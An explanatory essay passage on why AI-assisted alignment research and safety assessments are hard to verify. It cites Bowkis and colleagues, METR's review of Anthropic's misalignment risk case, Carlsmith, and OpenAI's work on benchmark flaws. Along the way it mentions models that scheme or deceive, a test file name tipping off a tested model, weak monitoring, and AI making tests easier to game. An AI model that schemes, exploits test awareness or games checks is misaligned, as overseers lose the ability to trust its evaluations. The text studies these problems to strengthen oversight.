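Training on approval leaves behind errors that are hard to notice. Bowkis and colleagues say AI agents may also make mistakes no human colleague would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. They add that agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully.

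Even if every piece of research is sound, combining the results can go wrong. Suppose a developer starts with no idea whether a system is scheming, and ten studies each double the odds that it is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the studies are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is roughly fifty times as high, even though a reviewer could find no error in any of the ten studies.

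A developer could simplify the calculation by relying on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Agents with the same training are also more likely to share assumptions than human researchers from different laboratories are. A mistaken assessment may be impossible to take back once a dangerous system is in use, whereas OpenAI could take back its advice about a flawed benchmark.

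A real assessment has already proved hard to check. Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the case for this in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

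METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers without that access could not have known. The review shows that experts can agree with a safety conclusion while finding the evidence for it inadequate. Limited capability is a reason to agree that will stop applying as models improve. The review does not show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong, or that training on human approval caused the weaknesses.

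### Iteration and outcomes in the world

Carlsmith is more hopeful and argues that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. The first systems to do this research would only have to match the best human experts, so people wouldn't yet need to judge the work of a superintelligence. Researchers already judge one another's work at that level, although they often have better reasons to trust a colleague's intentions than an AI's.

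Difficulties in judging AI output would also slow research that makes AI more capable, along with many profitable uses of AI, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other areas may matter less than mistakes in alignment, and solutions developed for other sciences may arrive too late to help with alignment.

Checks can also improve through use. Exposing the flaws in software benchmarks took several rounds of human review, but OpenAI reports that AI agents now make such flaws much easier to find. The agents and engineers chose overlapping categories of flaw in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. Better AI therefore makes tests harder to game by helping to expose their flaws, but it also makes them easier to game, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

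Real-world outcomes provide evidence that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion or a checker's design. For example, software may crash, an experiment may contradict a prediction, or a tenant who leaves early may end up in court. Such evidence can expose an error that every rater shared, but it can take months to arrive and covers only advice that somebody acted on. A tenant who wrongly believes that leaving early is forbidden may stay and never learn of the mistake.

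The case for aligning models by trial and error is strongest while failures are minor. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' written reasoning reveals their intentions or their behaviour is obviously deceptive. Developers can use these failures to find out which methods of supervision work, but they can't yet test whether the same methods will work on a system whose failures are harder to see.
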